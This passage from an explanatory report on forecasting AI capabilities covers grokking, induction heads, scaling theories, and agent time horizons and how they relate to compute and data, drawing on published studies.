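
| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
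|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorises the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit forms; excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Memorised answers disappear | Rises to almost 100% |

Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the network's parameters, causes the last stage. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the circuit does so with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, these networks did not grok.

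The circuit had therefore been growing for 8,000 passes before it showed in the scores. But Nanda and colleagues got the five angles from the finished network, and they say they have no way to predict when the change will come. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says researchers usually derive a progress measure at the end of training and then apply it to earlier snapshots.

A rising progress measure also doesn't guarantee that the skill will follow. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested alarms on 466 grokking runs. An alarm that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, when the training recipe stayed the same, but it was useless when the recipe changed. In some arithmetic runs, the right structure had formed but the skill was blocked. These runs seemed to make more progress than runs that were about to succeed,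 so no alarm could keep its false-alarm rate down to 5% on the arithmetic tasks.

One theory of grokking has led to correct predictions, though not about timing. Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that memorising becomes less efficient for a network as the dataset grows, while a general circuit stays equally efficient, so the two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it was trained further on too few examples, and that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size would generalise only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports.

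It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary language models. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking in tasks involving images, language and molecules, but also eliminated it from the arithmetic tasks where it is most dramatic. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappears when the network has enough data. Large language models train on enormous amounts of text, so long delays may be rare in them.

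### Induction heads

A second circuit, which includes an induction head, does appear in ordinary language models. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. This circuit uses two of them, in successive layers, to continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reaches "Mrs", the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely. The first head labels each token with the one before it, and the second, the induction head, finds the token labelled "Mrs" and copies it.

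Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1% to 2% of the way through training for a large model. To gauge how well a model uses what it has read, they measured how much lower its loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same period and then stayed there. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, even though that curve averages over thousands of predictions. Some predictions got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became less likely to predict "Mrs Potter" because "Mrs Dursley" had come before it.

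Olsson and colleagues used the mechanism to predict how a design change would affect the improvement. One-layer models normally never form induction heads, because the circuit needs two layers. The researchers let a head see each token together with its predecessor, which makes the circuit's first head unnecessary. If induction heads cause the improvement, it should then appear in one-layer models and perhaps come earlier in deeper ones, and both happened. In small models with only attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the improvement. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each and did not switch off any heads.

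Can a developer also predict when the heads will form? Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula that uses only settings chosen before training:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

N is the number of tokens at which the heads start to form, B the number of text sequences the model processes between updates, and C the length of each sequence in tokens. Predicted and observed values of N had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The Pythia models, a public family with many saved snapshots, used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives an N of about 0.8 billion. Howe found no induction heads in five sets of Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones at 2.1 billion, so the prediction is close but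 slightly early. The formula is a line fitted to past runs on well-chosen axes, and does not follow from a theory of how the circuit forms. Aoyama and colleagues also found that the heads never form if pairs of words recur too rarely or too unreliably in the training text.

The formula predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings. Howe tried to forecast individual runs by watching for the first of the two heads. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting values, copying ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The first head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs crossed it in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability. Ranking the runs by loss worked equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed a forecast window 300 steps wide and tested it on new runs with a different model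 width or a different artificial language. The forecast was right in 19 of 20 cases.

This is a true forecast, and a much narrower one than the 1,750-step spread among the original runs. Howe also found two conditions under which it fails. In a language where the first head is useful on its own, the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Also requiring early signs of copying behaviour removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, made the gap between the alarm and the skill 2.3 times longer. A proportional rule was more reliable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the skill, and a window based on this proportion was right in all five new runs.

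### Many jumps in a smooth curve

If circuits form suddenly, why does the loss usually fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is a sum of many small jumps. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. They also assume that the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

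p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to one, and α sets how quickly skills become rarer. On predictions that need a given skill, the loss is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. A model with the n most common skills therefore has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of predictions that need a rarer skill. Adding up the shares beyond n gives approximately

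L(n) − a ≈ (b − a)·n^−α / (α·ζ(α+1))

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in size too.

With α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Loss | Skill number 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | Absent |
| 99 | 0.0061 | Absent |
| 100 | 0.0060 | Present |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | Present |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the loss by only 1%, but the network goes from lacking that skill to having it completely. A forecaster who knows the exact loss curve can tell how many skills the next model will gain, but not which ones.

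To find out which, the forecaster would need to know how often predicting the training text requires each skill. In the Pythia models, loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. If α has that value, a skill needed a tenth as often requires a model about 8.4 times as large. Michaud and colleagues suggest this method of forecasting but did not try it. It might work for continuing a numbered list, whose frequency in text is easy to count. It would be much harder to apply to planning a cyberattack, which probably draws on many skills at once.

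The model works on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law, and networks learned each subtask abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language is thin. When the researchers sorted a small Pythia model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill, the sizes of the groups fell with a slope of −1.24, where the theory implies −1.08. Since α is the steepness of this slope minus one, the measured α is 0.24 and the theoretical one is 0.08. The researchers put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more, so the measurement can hardly test the theory. They also found that predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes, and admit that a smooth process might explain this more simply. A later paper, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), finds that Michaud's model accurately predicts how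 loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

### The part played by chance

Even a forecaster who knew how common a skill was could be wrong about a particular model, because developers start training from random parameter values and show the model its data in random order. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measures the effect of this randomness in 200 small transformers of each size, which were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, while others failed almost completely. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

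Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 15% chance that the skill will seem to emerge at the second size, a 34% chance at the third and a 23% chance at the fourth. There is also a 25% chance that a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. The same smooth rise in the odds can produce any of these results, and none of them shows a threshold in what the models can learn.

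There was also a real threshold, but at a much smaller size. No run succeeded until the transformers had at least three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. As soon as they reached that minimum, some runs succeeded and others failed. Above it, a forecaster can hope to predict only the probability of success at each size.

Repeating the experiment with large models would be too expensive, so the researchers took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced their final layers with random values and trained each 80 times. Exam questions from MMLU made up one tenth of the training data. The runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least as well as guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were in the better group. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to give its answer in the required form, so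 the experiment measured mastery of the multiple-choice format more than knowledge.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of this randomness in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size. One task was to finish repeating a string that the model had just read. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Among successful runs of the same size, the skill appeared at very different points in training, and on average it appeared earlier in larger models.

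In each case the probability of the correct answer rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. At the same time, several attention heads shifted their focus from the whole text to the few tokens that mattered. The researchers copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the previous snapshot and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the skill, which is good evidence that the model already had the rest of what it needed and that finding the pattern was the bottleneck. Experiments on artificial tasks support this. Longer texts made the patterns harder to find, and pointing the heads at the right tokens removed the delay. More heads also helped, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the pattern.

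The copying experiment does not forecast the skill, because the patterns come from a snapshot that already has it. Baherwani and colleagues also studied only simple skills and mostly tested each with a single example. Different examples of one task became solvable at different times, so a benchmark with many examples could improve more gradually than these curves suggest.

Estimating the probability of success also takes a lot of compute. If half of all runs succeed, ten runs give an estimate with a typical error of 16 percentage points, and 80 runs still leave an error of almost 6 points. Developers can do that many runs with small models, but would have to extrapolate the probability to larger ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* recommends such forecasts but does not test one on a larger model.

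### Theories that supply a threshold

Some researchers have tried to derive the point of change from theory. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) borrows from the mathematics of networks. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial language in which only certain entities can have certain properties. Each pairing in the training text acts as a link between an entity and a property. With few links there are only small, separate clusters, but once the number of links reaches about

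√(|E|·|K|)

where |E| is the number of entities and |K| the number of properties, a large share of them suddenly join into one cluster. A model could then infer pairings it has never seen. With 900 entities and 400 properties this takes about 600 links out of 360,000 possible ones, and four times as many entities would double the threshold. The researchers proposed this theory to explain jumps they had already observed. It predicts how the threshold moves when the language changes, which is more than a description, but they leave open whether it applies to natural text.

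In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory of composition in which predicting a piece of text requires several skills at once. They assume the scaling law holds and argue that making a model ten times larger should double the number of skills it can combine at the same level of competence. The theory predicts the rate at which combinations become possible, but not when a model will learn any particular skill.

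Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats a jump as a switch between two solutions. For a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, the preferred solution is the one with the lower value of

F = n·L + λ·ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L the solution's loss and λ its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, and a better one has a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 30. The learner prefers the simple one until it has seen about 20,000 examples and then switches. To calculate this in advance, a forecaster would need the loss and complexity of a solution that the network has not yet found. In practice researchers have used the theory to look back. Howe notes that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues detected stages of training with it only in retrospect, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025)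 uses related measurements to trace how the induction circuit grew in a two-layer model.

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) present the most general of these theories in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*. They derive mathematical conditions under which a model's performance settles towards a limit as its size, data and training grow without bound. They equate emergence with that limit and conclude that designs like GPT-2 meet the conditions but designs like GPT-1 do not. The theory might help a developer choose a design, but it does not predict the size at which a given skill will appear.

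### Could a developer be warned?

Howe's experiments are the best evidence that internal measurements can give a warning, and they suggest how much warning to expect. If a frontier model were to gain a skill on day 60 of its training, and the proportions from the small transformers held, the alarm would come on around day 51, with a forecast that the skill would appear between day 56 and day 69. That would be enough time to pause the run and test the model, but not to prepare society for what it can do.

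Developers currently cannot do even this for most of the skills that worry them. Howe's alarm depends on knowing which circuit forms first, and nobody knows this for deception or for finding security flaws. Developers also train a frontier model only once, so they cannot learn the usual gap between alarm and skill from repeated runs. Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the skill cannot develop, and no public set of models includes any. Howe recommends that developers build a library of such runs by removing the relevant training data or restricting the network's design.

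Smaller models could provide many of these runs if their circuits resembled those of the large one, but the circuits may differ. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters and found that all of them represented who did what to whom in a sentence. Switching off the neurons that responded to the doer of an action made the answers worse in the small models but better in the large ones. An alarm built on those neurons would have failed even within this range of sizes, and a frontier model is thousands of times larger.

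Finetuning smaller models, as Snell and colleagues did, currently gives earlier warning than internal measurements and requires no knowledge of circuits. But a developer training one frontier model needs to know whether that model is acquiring a skill. Internal measurements would be more useful for this, because a forecast from smaller models gives at best the probability that the skill will appear.

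## Long tasks as chains of steps

An agent that makes fewer mistakes can do much longer tasks, even if it learns no new skills. This might explain why time horizons have grown exponentially, and some forecasters think it also implies that growth must speed up.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of the idea. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success then falls with length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

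S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

If the task consists of n steps that each succeed with probability p, the chance of success is pⁿ, the same formula that produced jumps in all-or-nothing scores. Setting it equal to one half gives the 50% horizon in steps:

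n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69/(1 − p)

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.995 | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that scores on short tasks can make progress appear to be slowing while the horizon is still growing exponentially.

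In this model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so a horizon that doubles every seven months means an error rate that halves every seven months. The model alone therefore does not predict a bend in the trend. A forecaster would also need a reason to expect the error rate to start falling faster or slower.

### Steps that get harder

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task where a model could fail only in execution. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99, then named one word at a time. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

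All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 steps. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, its chance would have taken 69 steps to fall below 50%.

Long texts caused part of the decline, and the models' own mistakes caused the rest. The more of a model's earlier answers the researchers replaced with wrong ones, the less accurate it was at step 100. Larger models handled long texts better, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. Models trained to reason before answering did not lose accuracy this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

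Reasoning also let models add many more numbers in one go. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six without it. When they could reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up to 120 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 up to 432 and GPT-5 up to 2,176. METR puts their time horizons at 39, 68 and 137 minutes respectively. The models rank in the same order on both measures, but GPT-5's result is 18 times Gemini's on sums and only 3.5 times Gemini's on time horizon, so avoiding slips is only part of what METR's tasks require. METR would not count a long sum as a long task, because people could easily split it up and work in parallel.

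Reasoning models arrived at about the time METR's trend seems to steepen, so removing these self-inflicted errors may have contributed to the acceleration. But Sinha and colleagues described the effect in September 2025, after the apparent bend, so this is a later explanation rather than a forecast.

Steps can also get harder for models that reason. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small Qwen3 reasoning model chains of simple calculations, each using the result of the one before. In chains of 24 steps, the model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. With a constant error rate, the two counts would have been about the same. Longer lists of numbers in the instructions caused most of the difference, although they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao set the second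 half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the model made about as few errors as on a short chain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also did more than 30 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96.

### Why reliable horizons are so short

The constant-rate model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon for every model. METR has published these pairs, some of which it later revised:

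| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.09 |

Ord had only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons to compare, and considered their ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. The later ratios are too low to count as close. Ord's model also implies that both horizons grow at the same rate, as they had up to March 2025. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold.

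One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and 1 hour on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each group, but across all tasks its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. If its half-life on the easier group were only 16 hours, its 50% horizon would be 3 hours and its 80% horizon 40 minutes. Improvement on the easier tasks therefore lengthens the 50% horizon considerably but barely changes the 80% horizon, because nearly all failures on short tasks occur in the harder group. The table shows roughly this pattern. The explanation also fits GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks, most of which it solved either always or never.

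The other explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it recovers from its mistakes. According to Zhao, Ord adopted this view in 2026 and abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. People seem to show this pattern more strongly than AI agents. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's 2025 paper gives about 6%, because it halves the chance of success each time the task length doubles instead of squaring it.) But the data combine people of different ability, and that alone would make the success rate decline more slowly.

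Zhao proves that the success curves cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, tasks with constant failure rates that differ from one task to another can produce exactly the curve METR fits. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, because an agent that solves an easy task once will probably solve it again. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

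Zhao's main analyses of the repeated attempts gave no clear evidence that the failure rate falls during a task, and for several leading models the rate seemed to rise. Varied difficulty is therefore the better-supported explanation of the low ratios. However, the failure-rate result assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, which was false in Zhao's experiment.

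### The argument for an upward bend

Recovery matters to forecasters because an agent that noticed and repaired every mistake could finish a task of any length, and so would have no finite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers will one day build such an agent, the horizon must start growing faster than exponentially before then.

How strong this argument is depends on how recovery improves. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs a share r of its mistakes. The 50% horizon is then about 0.69/(0.01·(1 − r)) steps:

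| Mistakes repaired | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 69 steps |
| 50% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | about 6,900 steps |
| All | Unlimited |

If the repair rate r rises by ten percentage points a year, the horizon grows slowly at first, then very fast, and becomes infinite in the year r reaches 100%. If instead the share of unrepaired mistakes halves every year, the horizon doubles every year and stays finite. Both count as steady improvement, but the argument assumes something like the first. A forecaster could test part of this mechanism by measuring the repair rate separately from the horizon.

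A second argument is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. An agent may have to learn a lot to go from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, but someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. This is plausible for skills such as planning and keeping notes, but less obviously true of research, where a longer project often means a harder problem. People also have a finite horizon on METR's tasks, so an agent could match them on this measure with a finite horizon.

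Forecasters often represent superexponential growth by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time T, infinitely many doublings take

T·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10·T

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling. From a starting horizon h₀, the horizon after a time t is

h = h₀·(1 − t/(10·T))^(−6.6)

If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With a 5% reduction this would take 80 months, and with a 15% reduction about 27. The forecast date depends heavily on this percentage, which is very hard to estimate from a few years of noisy measurements.

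### AI 2027's curve and its record

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made this kind of curve famous. Its forecasting model gave substantial weight to the 10% rule, alongside ordinary exponential growth, and added a separate speedup from AI's contribution to AI research. The scenario's published graph projects that by March 2027, agents will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people years.

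The blogger titotal criticised the model two months later in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite in the formula above does not depend on h₀, so the curve reaches infinity on the same day whether today's agents can do an hour's work or a second's. This is especially damaging because it means that the measured horizon, the best data available, had little influence on the predicted date. Titotal also argued that the forecasters had given thin reasons for the shape of the curve, that their model matched earlier measurements poorly, and that the published graph had not come from the model. On METR's data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

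The published curve soon proved too high. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5. A commenter pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, apologised that the graph was a simplified version of their model, but maintained that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's path to very capable coding agents in 2027. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had measured. At 80% success it was just over an hour, about a quarter of the curve's value for two months earlier.

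The comparison for autumn 2026 is indirect. Naam compared the forecasts with the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. The AI 2027 curve is 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. The METR horizons converted from the matching models' capabilities-index scores are 33 and 41 times those figures. The curve was therefore about three times too high for those models on METR's kind of task, an error of only a few months because the curve is so steep. This does not show how the curve compares with the best model from any company.

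Growth could still be superexponential even though this curve was too high. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a four-month doubling time gave 6.7 hours for February 2026. With the same start and first doubling, the 10% rule gives 8.5 hours, and both figures are within the error range of METR's measurement. The two forecasts do not differ by a factor of two until late July 2026, when the lower one is about 18 hours, too long to measure reliably with METR's original tasks. Up to that point, the exponential with a recent doubling time had done about as well as the more elaborate curve.

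Naam's conversion gives the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which would favour the steeper curve. But if that figure is right, the 80% horizon had doubled every six or seven weeks since Claude Opus 4.6. Growth may have sped up enormously in those months, or the conversion may exaggerate long horizons. Some exaggeration seems likely, because the 80% horizon had lagged far behind the 50% horizon until then.

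### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and ordinary work often has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
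|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures also test the constant-rate model. The tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so under that model their success rate should be the square of the first group's, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were much higher. Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at a quarter of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

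The figures also suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work is partly a gap in reliability. A logistic curve like METR's, fitted to the two March rates, puts the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes. The October rates give about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes, and the 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's comparison implies for OpenAI. By these estimates, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's finding that real-world horizons grew far more slowly than forecast concerns 80% success, so it may not hold for 50%. However, each curve is fitted to only two rates, and the 80% figures extrapolate well below the shortest tasks in the table. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents different work in October than in March.

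An 80% horizon is a harsh measure for real work. METR mostly uses tasks that at least one person has finished, but an employee may give an agent a task that nobody could complete as described. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80% of them. Such tasks could therefore explain part of the gap.

Errors in METR's human times are unlikely to explain all of the gap. The matched METR estimates are 33 and 41 times the companies' own figures, far more than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler attributed to possible errors in those times. Other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

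METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff still did not find the evaluations that models designed useful, but they rated the newest attempts "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two ratings are too few to establish a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to check.

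Recovery from errors may partly explain this weakness. When a program fails an automatic test, the agent can see at once that it made a mistake and try again, but someone who chooses a poor research direction may not find out for months. If so, the share of mistakes an agent repairs will differ greatly between kinds of work. A forecaster who measured that share only on software with good tests would then predict the upward bend too early for other kinds of work.

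## The supply of compute, data and new training methods

AI models improve mainly because developers use more training compute, more efficient training algorithms and more data, and give finished models more time to reason before answering. A forecaster who measures these inputs separately might see one running short before capability growth slows.

### From inputs to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine compute and algorithms in one formula. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the compute is worth as much as a doubling of compute, so they multiply training compute C by an efficiency factor A. The time horizon h is then proportional to a power of the product:

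h ∝ (A·C)^γ

The estimate of γ, 0.454, comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. At that value, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. A single slope fitted both families well, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Many of the horizons were themselves estimated from benchmark scores.

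Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues put the improvement in algorithms at about 3.5-fold. Together these make the horizon grow by (4 × 3.5)^0.454, or 3.3-fold, a year. That is METR's original doubling time of seven months. The match is no test of the formula, because they calculated the 3.5 as whatever growth was left over after accounting for compute. The same formula gives the effect of a slowdown:

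| Compute grows each year | Algorithms improve each year | Horizon grows each year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| Not at all | 3.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 15 months |

If compute grows only twofold a year, the doubling time could be 9 months or 14, depending on whether algorithms slow down too. Whitfill and colleagues think they would, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments take compute. They borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

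dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much it helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under this equation, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a developer halves the growth rate of all its compute, the growth rate of the horizon therefore halves too. When the work of human researchers is included, it falls by about 45% instead. The equation leaves out AI systems that do the research themselves.

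Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years late. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower pace. If growth halves on some date, a milestone due one year after that date arrives one year late, and one due four years after it arrives four years late. The delays would be much longer if the projection also accounted for the flattening among the largest models, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

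The slowdown in compute is not due yet, so nobody can score it, but the forecast's starting point already looks wrong. Naam's conversion puts the best models of September 2026 at 107 to 160 hours, close to a working month of 167 hours and about three years ahead of even the forecast without a slowdown. If γ and compute growth have stayed the same, a doubling time of 131 days means that algorithms have been improving about 18-fold a year, not 3.5-fold. Whitfill and colleagues' uncertainty range for this number, about 2-fold to 37-fold, includes 18-fold. However, A covers everything other than training compute, including reasoning, so a forecaster who knows exactly how much compute developers will buy can still get the horizon badly wrong.

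### Forecasting limits from power, chips, money and data

Limits on physical inputs such as electricity are easier to work out. A data centre that draws one gigawatt can run about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about a third of that. In 100 days the data centre could complete a training run of about 2·10^27 operations, roughly four times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. At a typical rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $3.4 billion.

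If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would want a run a hundred times larger in a little over three years. With the same chips and 100 days of training, that run would take 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States, and cost $340 billion. Better chips and longer runs would reduce both figures, but probably not enough to keep the trend going for long. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* warns that the bottlenecks Epoch AI has identified might slow compute growth around 2030.

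Waiting times may slow compute scaling before the absolute limits do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists what a developer must arrange at each level of spending. The last column of this table adds a simple calculation, which assumes that a developer waits for the results of one tenfold increase before ordering the next.

| Spending on compute | What has to happen | Lead time | Fastest growth in spending |
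|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about 6 months | 100-fold a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years | 3- to 10-fold a year |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years | 2- to 3-fold a year |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years | 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year |

When compute grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold every 20 months, so lead times longer than that start to limit growth. Developers can avoid the wait by ordering before they know whether the last increase paid off, but they then risk an enormous loss.

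Data has been the hardest input to forecast. If developers increase model size and training text in equal proportion, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because they had underestimated how much text developers could use. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be good training material, and models can learn from the same text several times.

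In 2024, some people said that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was "hitting a wall". But Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress to the same year. Whether or not pretraining had slowed, developers had found another way to use compute.

### The bend of 2024

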